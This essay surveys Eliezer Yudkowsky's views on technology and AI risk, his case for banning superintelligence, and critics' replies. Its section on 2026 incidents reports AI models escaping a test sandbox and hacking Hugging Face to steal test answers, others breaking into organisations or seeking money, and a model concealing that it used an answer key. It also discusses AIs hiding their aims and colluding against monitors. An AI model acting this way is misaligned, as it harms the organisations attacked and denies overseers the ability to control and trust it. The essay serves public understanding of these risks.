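# Eliezer Yudkowsky and MIRI: support for technology, with an exception for AGI

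## Yudkowsky's early support for technology and his first exception

Eliezer Yudkowsky is an American writer and AI researcher who wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI worldwide. He says he grew up siding with engineers against regulators, and he still thinks the engineers were right in most of those disputes. He believes technology in general should be free to advance, with superhuman AI as an exception. He described how he came to both positions in a series of blog posts in 2008, long before his call for a halt made him widely known.

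The exception covers artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of intellectual work a human can do, and above all superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human in every field. Yudkowsky worries that nobody yet knows how to solve alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue the goals its makers intend. The rule has roots in two older bodies of thought, libertarianism and transhumanism. Libertarians distrust state force and believe people should be free to act and trade unless they harm others. Transhumanists believe people should be free to use technology to extend life and improve body and mind. Yudkowsky is plainly a transhumanist, and he is a libertarian with reservations. In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, he told the science writer John Horgan that the test is whether a person imagining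 power thinks first of laws to pass or of laws to repeal, and added that he was not "an absolute libertarian". He now calls himself a liberaltarian.

Yudkowsky is self-taught and did not attend high school or college, according to Wikipedia's article *Eliezer Yudkowsky*. In 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013 and is now a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California. The "singularity" in the old name is the moment when smarter-than-human minds begin to shape the future. The institute originally aimed to bring that moment about by building the kind of AI that Yudkowsky now wants banned.

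### A childhood on the engineers' side

*Raised in Technophilia* (Yudkowsky, 2008) begins with a remark by Yudkowsky's father that if the present system had existed a hundred years ago, lawmakers would have outlawed the car to protect the saddle industry. Commenters pointed out that something close to this did happen. "Red flag" laws restricted early cars so heavily that they were nearly useless, and several places in the United States had rules protecting the horse trade.

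At nine, Yudkowsky read *A Step Farther Out* by the science-fiction writer Jerry Pournelle. Pournelle was answering Paul Ehrlich and the Club of Rome, who warned that the Earth was running out of resources, and people who feared nuclear power and wanted to regulate it out of existence. (One reader objected that the Club of Rome had forecast trouble for the early twenty-first century, not for the next few years, so Yudkowsky may have read a weakened version of the opposing case.) The book led him to see history as a repeated battle between the scientists and engineers who had raised living standards since the Dark Ages and the people who had opposed smallpox vaccination, anaesthetics in childbirth and the steam engine.

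He was most contemptuous of people who took a middle position, saying that technology benefits humanity only when governments regulate it properly. He asked whether humanity would have done better with a sincere public debate and a committee on the adoption of fire. He called these people pretenders to "Deep Wisdom". He thought they wanted applause for sounding mature and assumed that the truth always lies halfway between two camps.

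In 2008, when he already feared AI, Yudkowsky still thought that his younger self had picked roughly the right opponents. He regretted inferring that anyone who avoided everything those opponents did must be on the right track. He also admitted that his contempt for them had slowed him down, because any step back from full speed felt like joining the pretenders. This helps explain his later politics. He did not reach his exception by becoming more moderate about technology in general, and he has little sympathy for people who did.

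### The drug-approval figures

Yudkowsky's main evidence that caution kills comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve new drugs before companies can sell them. The economist Robin Hanson had raised the subject on Overcoming Bias, a blog they both wrote for at the time, by asking about drugs that other countries approve sooner. A commenter answered with thalidomide, a sedative that deformed about 10,000 children worldwide but only 17 in the United States, where the FDA had not approved it. Yudkowsky replied that somebody should also count the people who die waiting for drugs that turn out to work. He cited an estimate that the FDA's longer process prevents 5,000 casualties a year and causes at least 20,000 to 120,000. By that estimate, slow approval does 4 to 24 times as much harm as good, even without counting the drugs that companies never develop because approval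 costs too much.

The estimate almost certainly comes from Gieringer's *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval* (1985), an article in the journal of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Gieringer's figures are 5,000 casualties prevented and 21,000 to 120,000 lives lost *per decade*, but Yudkowsky wrote "per year". The error makes the totals ten times too large but doesn't change their ratio. At 120,000 a year, waiting for the FDA would have accounted for about one in twenty American deaths in 2008.

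Gieringer used falling death rates to estimate how many lives were lost to delays in drug approval. He asked medical experts how much of the fall in deaths from diseases such as high blood pressure, stroke and pneumonia between 1950 and 1977 was due to new drugs. From their answers, he estimated that the drugs prevented 50 to 102 deaths per 100,000 people. If all of those gains had come a year later, 32,000 to 76,000 more people would have died each decade, depending partly on whether tuberculosis drugs are included. Reported approval times for important drugs averaged between 8 and 19 months, so he scaled the low figure down to an 8-month delay (21,000 deaths) and the high figure up to a 19-month delay (120,000).

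To estimate the benefit, he listed the large drug disasters of 1950 to 1980 and asked what would have happened if the United States had suffered them at the rate of other developed countries. He arrived at about 1,000 more deaths and 8,000 more injuries over the thirty years, which he rounded up to 5,000 casualties a decade, with 10,000 as a worst case. Using the worst case halves the ratio, to between 2 and 12. However, most of the casualties prevented are injuries, while everything on the cost side is a death, so counting them equally makes the ratio too low. *Quotations*, a collection of economists' views that critics of the FDA compiled, reprints the passage with a bracketed warning that the 5,000 are "not lives".

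Gieringer acknowledged that his estimates were rough. Some gains did not depend on when a drug was approved. For example, doctors neglected blood-pressure drugs for years after they became legal. Most of the lives in his table were saved by drugs approved before 1962, when delays were short. But he also left out non-fatal illness and every drug that regulation had kept off the market altogether. His best example is beta blockers, heart drugs that can prevent second heart attacks. Evidence for this use existed in 1974, but the FDA didn't approve it until 1981, and he estimated that 45,000 to 70,000 people died because of the delay.

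A reader of Yudkowsky's essay rightly pointed out a more basic problem. The figures ignore the quack remedies that never reach the market because a regulator exists. Gieringer compared a slow regulator with faster foreign ones, so his numbers support quicker approval but provide very little evidence about having no approval at all. He did want to end compulsory approval and let patients buy unapproved drugs with a clear warning, but he needed a separate argument for that, about how well warnings work.

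Later research supports the narrower claim. From 1992, drug companies paid fees that let the FDA review applications faster. *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), put the combined gain to producers and consumers at $18 billion to $31 billion. NBER's summary, *The Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, puts the safety loss from faster review at no more than about 56,000 life-years, or $5.6 billion at a common valuation of $100,000 per life-year. The gain was therefore at least three times the loss. The working paper warns that this calculation lumps all classes of drugs together.

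Economists as a whole are less hostile to the FDA than this might suggest. Daniel Klein and Charlotta Stern surveyed members of the American Economic Association, and of those who answered, 48% strongly supported FDA regulation, 22% supported it mildly, and 14% opposed it (Econlib, 2005). Economists who publish on the subject tend to oppose it, at least in the critics' collection.

Yudkowsky returned to the theme in *Inadequate Equilibria*, his 2017 book on why institutions fail in ways that everyone inside them can see. The book several times discusses infants who suffered liver damage from the fats in their intravenous food while a better formula lacked FDA approval. He spreads the blame more widely than he did in 2008, to hospitals, researchers and funders as well as the FDA. None of them gains much by fixing the problem alone.

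Another reader of the 2008 essay objected that drugs may still be a poor guide to technology as a whole, and that the historical record cannot account for the growing destructive power of inventions. An unsafe steam engine in the 1800s could kill dozens of people. Yudkowsky had run into this problem himself about ten years earlier.

### Nanotechnology and the plan to build AI first

The technology that troubled Yudkowsky was molecular nanotechnology, meaning still-hypothetical machines that would assemble things molecule by molecule and might copy themselves. He was enthusiastic about it at first. In November 1996 he wrote a letter titled *Nanotechnology: Just the beginning* to someone who had praised nanotechnology in *Fortune* magazine, recommending the "far more powerful" technologies for enhancing intelligence.

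Yudkowsky's optimism about technology first weakened in 1997 or 1998, when he was about eighteen. Other technophiles were arguing that defence against hostile nanomachines would be easy, and some of them spoke of unassailable walls of diamond. Yudkowsky answered that diamond does not withstand a nuclear weapon and that attack had been beating defence since 1945. He also pointed out that nobody could secure computer networks, even though engineers can inspect and control every bit in them. By the end of the argument, he had realized that all intelligent life from Earth might die. Until then he had assumed that progress could kill people but that the future itself was safe.

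Yudkowsky decided that AI had to come before nanotechnology, since a superintelligence could deal with the danger. He thought researchers should pursue AI "full steam ahead", as he had already been planning to do, and did not conclude that anyone should stop nanotechnology. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo* records that in 1999 he expected a nanotechnology disaster between 2003 and 2015 and put the chance of human extinction at 70% or more. No such disaster occurred in that period. The failed forecast is relevant to judging his present ones, though it is only indirect evidence about AI.

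The episode also shows that he reserved the exception for technologies he considered probable causes of human extinction. Carl Shulman, a researcher on catastrophic risk, asked in a comment on the essay about engineered plagues, nuclear weapons and robotic weapons. Yudkowsky replied that he had noticed the risk from plagues after the risk from nanotechnology, and that the other two had never struck him as probable causes of *total* extinction. So a technology that might kill hundreds of millions of people would still fall under the general rule. Shulman then asked how low the probability of extinction had to be before it stopped mattering, but the thread contains no answer. The question is still fair, because a low threshold would extend the exception to many more technologies.

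### How he dropped the plan

It made sense to build AI first only if the AI would be good, and at that time Yudkowsky thought goodness came with intelligence. On a mailing list, Yudkowsky (1998) wrote that people could rely on future minds to follow sound moral reasoning, though there would be "a REAL problem" if morality did not bind them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom doubted that goodness came with intelligence. He observed that some very intelligent humans are wicked, and that it was hard to see why this should become impossible above some level of intelligence.

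Yudkowsky's own doubts began in 2000 with what he took for a small gap in the theory. As he recalls in *That Tiny Note of Discord*, another of the 2008 posts, it occurred to him that some people would prefer an AI not to kill them even if life had no meaning and nothing was objectively right. They presumably included Brian Atkins, who was paying for the new institute. Yudkowsky felt he owed Atkins an AI with some morality to fall back on, so he had to ask for the first time how a programmer would write one. He set out a design in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* ("Friendly AI" was his name for what researchers now call aligned AI), but he still did not slow down.

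Yudkowsky changed his mind about AI development in late 2002. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, dated 30 September 2008, he recalls looking back at his 1997 AI proposals and realizing that, to the extent they meant anything, they would have killed everyone. "My childhood technophilia finally broke," he writes. He had thought it was enough to do better than rival projects, but even the best project might fail. He resolved to build nothing until he knew positively that it was safe.

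Yudkowsky's rule was for builders, and he was not yet asking for a law. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, saw the weakness at once. He commented under the post that solving safety would take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so a careful project would probably lose to a careless one. Another commenter replied that there is no point in being the first to build a machine that destroys you. Both were right, so one careful project cannot protect anybody. Either safety research has to be finished before anyone builds a powerful AGI, or somebody has to stop the other projects.

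Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who once headed research at Yudkowsky's institute, remembers the order of events differently. In *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong*, he says that Yudkowsky visited his company Webmind in New York in 2000 to persuade its staff to "maybe stop" building AGI, or at least to think hard about safety. On the same visit, Yudkowsky showed him Flare, a programming language he was developing to build AGI himself. Goertzel sees a decades-long contradiction between Yudkowsky's belief that only he can build AGI safely and his belief that anyone who builds it will kill everyone.

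The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. In 2000 Yudkowsky had just begun to worry about an AI's morality, and he could well have urged caution on others while continuing his own project. The 2008 posts are about when he himself stopped. Goertzel wrote some twenty-five years after the visit, in a hostile review of Yudkowsky's book, but his account adds a possibility that the posts leave out, that Yudkowsky may have applied the exception to other people's AI before he applied it to his own. If so, it became a principle only in 2002, when he gave up the idea that being the best candidate was enough.

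### Transhumanism and the objection from Torres

None of this changed what Yudkowsky wanted technology for. In his short 2007 essay "Transhumanism as Simplified Humanism", he argues that transhumanism is humanism without the special cases. Nearly everyone agrees that it is good to save a child's life or cure a sick 45-year-old. A transhumanist says the same about someone aged 95 or 120, and sees no age at which life turns from good to bad. By the same reasoning, Yudkowsky argues that if it is good to prevent a loss of intelligence, it is also good to increase intelligence.

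Yudkowsky's wish for enhancement and his dislike of drug regulation both appear in a December 2002 message, which a commenter quotes under *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. He wrote that he would like to see organisations work on raising human intelligence, if they had at least a hundred million dollars a year and some way around the legal problems with the FDA. He was specialising in AI partly because nobody would fund work on human intelligence.

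Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist (someone who gives great moral weight to the far future), thinks these hopes are the real problem. In Torres's view, Yudkowsky and his allies want too much technology, and their warnings about AI hide this. Torres (2026), in *AI Safety, Explained*, recalls that in 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy proposed moratoria on whole fields of dangerous research. Torres argues that Bostrom and Yudkowsky could not accept this because there would be no posthuman future among the stars without the technologies Joy wanted to halt. Bostrom's term "existential risk" covers any event that would prevent such a future, so never building superintelligence would count as a catastrophe. Torres concludes that an "aligned" AI, in the field's traditional sense, simply means one that delivers the utopia.

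The nanotechnology episode partly supports Torres. The young Yudkowsky thought nanotechnology would probably kill everyone, and he responded by asking for a more powerful technology. Torres's claim about alignment is weaker. An AI could do exactly what its makers intend and leave humanity much as it is, and a person with no interest in becoming posthuman has good reason to want that. Torres's history also fits the present Yudkowsky poorly, because Yudkowsky now asks for the kind of ban that Joy wanted, in the field he once cared about most.

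Ozy Brennan had already answered earlier versions of this criticism in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, published in the magazine *Asterisk*. TESCREAL is the acronym that Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru use for transhumanism, longtermism and several related movements. Brennan grants that the label identifies assumptions that many people in Silicon Valley share without noticing. But Brennan argues that Torres is the one asking for extreme sacrifices, having called for people "to slow down or completely halt further technological innovation" and for an end to economic growth. For most of history only half of all children lived to fifteen, and 96% do now. Premature babies and people on ventilators would die without the control over nature that Torres deplores. Brennan allows that Torres may have overstated their own view.

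*Raised in Technophilia* makes the same argument, weighing the unseen victims of caution against the visible victims of technology. The argument doesn't challenge Yudkowsky's exception. Brennan notes that Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. Yudkowsky and Torres disagree about nearly every other possible invention.

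## The 2023 TIME article and the argument that AGI is different

The rule Yudkowsky set in 2002 applied only to himself, but in 2023 he asked governments to stop everyone from training large new AI models. TIME published his article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, on 29 March, about two weeks after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4.

### What the article asks for

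Yudkowsky was responding to an open letter that called on AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. He thought a pause would be better than nothing and respected the people who signed, but he did not sign himself. The letter was about AI that can compete with humans, while he worried about AI smarter than humans, and thought a laboratory might cross that line without noticing. He also knew of no plan for survival that needed only six months. AI research had taken more than sixty years to get this far, and he guessed that making superhuman AI safe enough not to kill everyone could take at least half as long. He asked for the following instead:

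- Governments would halt all new large training runs (the computations, on many specialised chips, that produce the most capable models). The halt would be worldwide and have no end date, and governments and militaries would get no exemption.
- They would shut down the large clusters of chips on which companies train these models.
- They would cap the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI, and lower the cap over the years as better algorithms get more out of the same chips.
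- They would track every such chip sold.
- They would immediately make agreements with one another to keep the banned work from moving abroad.
- If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, the members would be willing to destroy it by airstrike, and would fear a war less than a breach of the moratorium.

As algorithms improve, dangerous training needs less hardware. The cap on computing power would therefore fall to cover smaller and smaller computers, making the ban hard to keep narrow.

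Yudkowsky did not expect governments to do any of this. In an addendum two days later, he wrote that he expected everyone to die, and that he had spent twenty years trying to create other options. In a later comment under a copy of the article, he wrote that he was still not very optimistic about policy, but that "there is just nothing else left."

### Airstrikes and nuclear weapons

Many readers thought Yudkowsky had called for nuclear war. Vice, for example, ran the headline *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*. In his addendum, Yudkowsky explained that he meant conventional strikes on a data centre, even if its owner had nuclear weapons and threatened to retaliate with them. The member countries would accept some risk of nuclear retaliation but would not use nuclear weapons first. He wrote that the taboo against first use still made sense to him.

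The headline had some basis, because Yudkowsky writes in the article that governments should give preventing extinction by AI a higher priority than preventing a full nuclear exchange. This follows from the distinction he made in 2008 between total extinction and lesser disasters. He would risk a war that leaves survivors in order to avoid an event that leaves none. Anyone who thinks AI is unlikely to kill everyone will consider this a terrible trade-off, but the article doesn't propose starting a nuclear war.

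He also stated the threat bluntly because, if Russia wrongly believed that the members would back down, it might build the cluster and cause the war that both sides wanted to avoid. He conceded that most treaties bind only the countries that sign them, and that striking one that hadn't signed would be extraordinary. He cited Israel's 1981 airstrike on Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi reactor, as a precedent. The comparison is imperfect because Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

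### What he wants to keep

In the article, Yudkowsky says that with complete freedom to write the law, he might make one exemption to the ban, for AI trained solely on problems in biology and biotechnology. Developers could not train it on text from the internet, and they would have to stop training before it began to talk or plan. If the exemption complicated the ban at all, he would drop it.

The exemption for biotechnology was never a firm part of the proposal, but it shows what Yudkowsky is afraid of. It would allow a powerful AI tool for making drugs, but not one with general knowledge of the human world or the ability to plan. A person who distrusted technology in general would hardly start by exempting biotechnology. The exemption would also protect some of the medical progress that he accuses the FDA of delaying.

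Yudkowsky also wants to use biotechnology to increase human intelligence, as he already wanted to in 2002. In 2025, he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On the book's website, *Why would making humans smarter help?* says that alignment looks solvable in principle but is far beyond today's researchers, who cannot reliably tell a real solution from one that merely seems right. People "one or two steps" beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann might be able to, and they would share ordinary human motives, which an AI might not. Yudkowsky and Soares add that carefully targeted biotech AI might speed the work, much as the 2023 exemption would allow.

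*Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, a companion page from If Anyone Builds It, calls for scientists, investors and regulators who want "innovation-positive" rules. It links to articles on embryo selection, gene editing in embryos and adults, and brain-computer interfaces. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, tsvibt (2025) writes that Yudkowsky sees enhancement as a main way out of the danger, perhaps the main one, provided that somebody delays AGI first.

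That condition matters because Yudkowsky and Soares think enhanced researchers would need years or decades, and could not win a race against AI companies. They are also unsure that enhancement would work, and they concede that a small group of very clever people might try to seize power. To address that risk, they propose enhancing people slowly, choosing people who are visibly altruistic, and putting them in well-designed institutions. They would not accept similar precautions as an answer for AI, so they need a reason to think AI is different.

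### The argument from having no second try

Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review for the legal site Lawfare, summarises much of the book's case. Together with Yudkowsky's essays, it gives an argument in four steps:

1. Developers grow an AI instead of designing it. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the system performs well. Nobody can read off from the weights how it will behave in a new situation.
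2. The AI may have aims that its makers did not intend, and may conceal them. Training a system to succeed also trains it to pursue goals, in the sense that a chess program "wants" to win. A clever enough system would behave well for as long as humans could still correct it, whatever its goals were.
3. Control therefore has to work on the first critical try, when an AI first becomes able to kill everyone. Every earlier test is on an AI that cannot.
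4. If control fails at that point, nobody survives to learn from the mistake.

Yudkowsky defends the claim about the first critical try in an essay of May 2026, *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*. His main comparison is with space probes, which engineers can't reach to repair. NASA built the Viking 1 Mars lander to accept software updates by radio. In 1982 an update meant to protect its battery accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna, and NASA never regained the contact it needed to send a correction. The Mars Observer, launched in 1992, went silent three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel vapours had leaked past a valve and collected in the pipes during eleven months of weightlessness, conditions that no test on Earth had reproduced.

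He uses the Maginot Line, France's chain of border forts, to answer people who say that developers will get many tries. France had learned from the First World War and got many chances to fight individual German soldiers, but it had only one chance to prepare for the invasion of 1940. The Germans came through the Ardennes forest, where the forts were weakest. They crossed the border one battalion after another, but France still had no time to rebuild its defences.

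Yudkowsky claims that experiments on weaker AIs can teach developers something, but not enough, because the conditions will change when mistakes matter most. Lending someone ten dollars does not show whether you can trust them with a billion, since a clever thief would return the ten. NASA knew the relevant physics almost exactly and still lost the Mars Observer, and AI developers understand their systems far less well. He thinks a wise engineer would see that the task is too hard and refuse it.

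On this argument, Yudkowsky can consistently want both a weaker drug regulator and a total ban on superintelligence. A harmful drug injures the people who take it and sometimes their children, as thalidomide did, but doctors eventually notice, companies withdraw the drug, and regulators demand better tests of the next one. A reactor accident is worse in one respect, because it harms neighbours who never agreed to the risk, some of them in other countries. But after Chernobyl, engineers could still modify the other reactors of the same design. A permissive rule is tolerable for drugs and reactors because people can learn from such failures. If a superintelligence killed everyone, including all the people who had objected to it, nobody would be left to correct the mistake.

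However, the lack of a second try would make a failure worse, but a task that allows only one try can still be easy. The case for a ban therefore also depends on how likely failure is, given how much developers can learn beforehand.

Several AI safety researchers pressed this point in the comments on the essay. Sam Marks agreed that there will be critical tries, but thinks that work with weaker AIs can substantially lower the chance of disaster. Developers can study how to align and control them, use them to do safety research, and strengthen the world's defences. How much this helps depends on the time available and on how closely the weaker AIs resemble the stronger ones. Marks said the essay had not changed his mind about any of this. Yudkowsky's defenders replied that the essay was only meant to establish that there is no second try, and that he gives his reasons for expecting failure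 elsewhere. That is fair, but it means people can accept everything in the essay and still reject the ban.

### Whether anyone can test the argument

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) are more hostile in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They founded the AI company Mechanize, and they open by noting that critics say their work will destroy the world. They object that the book makes no predictions about today's systems that could prove it wrong. When chatbots turned out to be friendly, Yudkowsky and Soares said this was weak evidence because companies had trained them to be friendly. Barnett and his co-authors compare this with suspecting, without specific evidence, that a colleague's home-made cookies are poisoned. *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, similarly complains that an extraordinary claim rests on thought experiments.

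A reader of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that an argument about future systems can be sound before those systems exist, and that the worst behaviour may not appear until an AI is very capable. That is right, and the cookie comparison also relies on long experience of colleagues, who very rarely poison anyone, while nobody has such experience of superintelligence. But if good behaviour in weak systems counts for little, so should bad behaviour, and the book's website cites a good deal of it. Some steps in the argument are easier to test than others. Researchers can check now whether they can read an AI's weights and whether AIs ever conceal what they are doing. Nobody, including the optimists, can check in advance whether safety methods will still work on an AI that could kill everyone.

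Barnett and colleagues also say that the bad behaviour on the website's list, such as blackmail, cheating and praise for Hitler, is recognisably human and so cannot be evidence of "alien" drives. Another reader pointed out that a superintelligent human with selfish wishes would be dangerous too.

Their best objection is to the sharp division between "before" and "after". There are many degrees of power between a helpless program and one that can conquer the world. Microsoft, for example, falls in between, since it is hard to shut down but unable to wipe out humanity. They argue that AIs will pass through the same range and that developers will find and fix problems along the way, as OpenAI did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. They add that human enhancement, which Yudkowsky favours, would also eventually produce people able to defeat everyone else, yet nobody says that it allows only one try.

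Yudkowsky replies that gradual change helps only if the defenders have time to learn and rebuild, and his example is the advance through the Ardennes. Human generations take decades, while AI companies release new models every few months. This is a good reason to slow AI down but a weaker reason to stop it altogether, because at a slow enough pace the intermediate stages would be as useful as Barnett and his co-authors say.

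Kraus is more sympathetic to the book but thinks it leaves three questions open. One is how hard alignment is. Kraus points out that evolution, the book's main analogy for training, had no engineer who could pause it and run tests, and that AI might help solve alignment. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI able to solve alignment would already be too dangerous to trust, and that humans could not tell whether its solution was correct. Kraus finds it hard to rule out an AI that is clever enough to help and still reliably harmless.

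Kraus also doubts that a hostile AI would win, because other AIs could monitor it and better security at laboratories could stop it from copying itself. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that humans would not know how to keep the other AIs loyal, and that the AIs might cooperate with one another instead. This reply works only if alignment is as hard as they think, since a conspiracy would be difficult if most AIs were even roughly loyal.

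Finally, Kraus disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about what will happen before superintelligence arrives. In their book's story of a takeover, intelligence agencies detect an AI's cyberattacks but blame human hackers, and nobody regulates AI. Kraus thinks visible harm would alarm people much sooner. Yudkowsky and Soares say humanity responds badly to shocks. Events in 2026 began to provide some evidence on this question.

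### The AI incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a closed environment during a test of their hacking skills and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the test's answers. The attack took "tens of thousands of automated actions", according to Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026). Anthropic then reviewed its records and found that several of its Claude models had broken into three organisations, as early as April. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* reports that one model had tried to access money without permission. The damage in all these cases appears to have been limited.

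*The Hugging Face Incident*, by Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten, lists the mitigating facts. OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards, the test was about hacking, and the test environment may have been badly built. Alexander still counts the attack as misalignment, because the AI pursued its task in ways its makers never intended. In *Are We at War with AI Agent "Civilizations"?*, the computer scientist Newport calls the explanation for the "swarms" of agents in the attack "relatively mundane". He may well be right, but Yudkowsky's argument does not depend on an exotic mechanism.

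Alexander also describes an earlier test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos came across an answer key. A tool for reading the model's internal activity showed it working out how to hide what it had done. This is direct evidence that an AI can conceal its actions. It is also evidence that developers can sometimes see inside a system they have grown, which makes the first step of the argument slightly less bleak.

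The incidents support one claim by Barnett and his co-authors, that there is a period in which AIs do serious harm and humans can still correct them. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* reports that OpenAI paused training, deactivated the unreleased model involved and restricted access to it. But the agent was loose for almost a week, and it had already taken the test answers it was seeking from Hugging Face when OpenAI discovered that its own models were responsible. The incident did not show whether OpenAI could have stopped a more capable system that was trying to stay free.

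The economist Tyler Cowen took the mild outcome as a reason to worry less. Alexander replied that light rain at the edge of a hurricane is little evidence of conditions at the centre. He was assuming that the danger grows with capability, which is part of the dispute, but AI's ability to hack has certainly grown. Soares made the same point more cautiously in *When AI goes rogue* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star: "We're not there yet, but that's the trajectory we're on". John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, is calmer. He told AP in *OpenAI Says Rogue AI Models Broke Free From Human Control* (2026) that the skills that let models attack computers also help people defend them.

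The public reaction fits Kraus's expectations better than the book's story. Hugging Face did not know at first who had attacked it, but within weeks more than 1,300 people in the AI industry had asked the US government to support an international effort to "deliberately pace" the most advanced AI. That request is much weaker than the ban Yudkowsky wants. An outside investigator of the incident, writing in Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

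## His dispute with the effective accelerationists

Some of Yudkowsky's most hostile critics agree with him about almost every technology except AI. They call themselves effective accelerationists, or e/acc, and want technology, especially AI, developed as fast as possible. The name plays on effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reason to try to do the most good it can. Many effective altruists worry about AI.

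The founder of effective accelerationism posted on Twitter as Beff Jezos, a pun on Jeff Bezos, and announced the movement in May 2022, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. In December 2023 Forbes identified him as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who founded the AI hardware company Extropic, according to Fortune (2023). Verdon had friends who worked on powerful technologies and were depressed at being treated as villains. "Let's make an ideology where the engineers and builders are heroes," he recalled thinking, as quoted in DT Next's *The Automation Race*. Yudkowsky had found much the same ideology in Pournelle's book at age nine.

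Verdon's enemies, however, included Yudkowsky's allies. In a March 2023 conversation, transcribed in diyhpl.us' *Twitter Spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), he said that he and his friends had bonded over mocking effective altruists, AI safety and the wider "hallmonitor complex" of people who want to control everyone's lives.

### The two manifestos

Jezos and bayeslord (another pseudonym) wrote the movement's founding text, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022). They start from the physicist Jeremy England's work on how matter organises itself to capture and use up energy. From this they infer that the universe favours life, then intelligence, then ever larger civilisations. They also regard capitalism as a form of intelligence, because it moves resources towards whatever helps civilisation grow.

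Verdon and his co-author use a theorem from the biologist Ronald Fisher in their case against regulation. As they state it, the average fitness of a population rises in proportion to how much fitness varies among its members. Natural selection has no effect if all the members are alike. They apply this to companies and technologies, arguing that regulators reduce variety and so slow civilisation's adaptation. They also argue that no regulator understands such a complicated system well enough to steer it. But the theorem describes only how fast a population adapts, which doesn't help the members that lose, and humanity would be one of them if Yudkowsky is right about superintelligence.

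*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* professes "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" for intelligence and life, and criticizes transhumanism as too attached to the human form. Verdon calls himself a post-humanist and thinks consciousness will have to move into other materials to reach the stars. The manifesto argues that humans would never have evolved if every ancestral species had feared its successors. It also tells readers not to worry about "zombies", highly intelligent machines with no inner experience, on the grounds that conscious minds will outcompete them. The reason it gives is a conjecture that consciousness appears naturally once intelligence passes a certain scale.

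One reader answered with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the "will of the universe" is for her nutrients to return to the soil. The objection is sound, because even if physics did predict which kinds of matter will spread, people would still have to decide whether to help them spread.

Marc Andreessen, a prominent venture capitalist, took up the cause in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023), published on 16 October 2023. He put Beff Jezos first on his list of the movement's "patron saints". Andreessen values humans much more than Verdon does. He wants a human population of at least 50 billion, and he insists that machines work for people.

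When he was young, Yudkowsky could have written much of Andreessen's manifesto. Andreessen says the precautionary principle, the rule that a new technology should wait until it is shown to be safe, would have prevented nearly all progress since fire. He blames it for the failure to build civilian nuclear power and regrets that the United States never built the 1,000 reactors President Nixon wanted by 2000. He also counts the unseen deaths that caution causes, as Yudkowsky did with the FDA. He argues that slowing AI will lead to deaths, and that letting people die whom AI could have saved "is a form of murder".

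Yudkowsky and Andreessen disagree about the risk of human extinction. Andreessen lists "existential risk" with "sustainability" and "tech ethics" among ideas he considers demoralising. His only response to the possibility of AI escaping human control is his belief that people will always be the masters of technology.

### Whether Yudkowsky and Verdon agree about the facts

In December 2023 Yudkowsky was willing in theory to debate Verdon, according to Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who covers AI and shares many of Yudkowsky's fears. But Yudkowsky could not see what they would debate, because they seemed to agree about which actions would lead to which outcomes. They disagreed about whether the outcome was good, as Verdon thought, or terrible, as Yudkowsky did.

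Mowshowitz also read Verdon as someone who thinks acceleration would probably end humanity and accepts this. Based on surveys, he estimated that only about 15% of e/acc supporters endorse that position. Robin Hanson comes closer to that position than most e/acc supporters do. He expects machines with very different values to replace biological humans, but he regards the machines as humanity's descendants and thinks the alternative is worse.

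However, Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* quotes Verdon as giving an existential catastrophe from AGI a "zero or near zero probability". If he meant that humans will survive, then he and Yudkowsky disagree about the facts after all. But Bostrom uses the term "existential catastrophe" to mean the loss of a great future among the stars. A person with no allegiance to biology might not count it as a catastrophe if conscious machines replaced humans and had that future instead.

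Yudkowsky's defenders complain that critics portray him as indifferent to consciousness, when he plainly values it. One defender described e/acc as a philosophy of "alignment by default", in which markets will keep AI from exterminating people because their deaths would be an economic loss. That seems optimistic, since the loss would restrain an AI only if it still needed human workers or customers.

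Yudkowsky does not insist that future minds be biological either. He has said he would like to fill the galaxies with "sapient and sentient life that looks about itself with wonder". Soares has written that people could in principle build an AI that cares about other minds, love and fun, but his strong guess is that AIs will not care about these things by default. He also doubts that they would care about anything strange but wonderful instead. In 1998, Yudkowsky himself held a view close to Verdon's, trusting future minds to follow sound moral reasoning.

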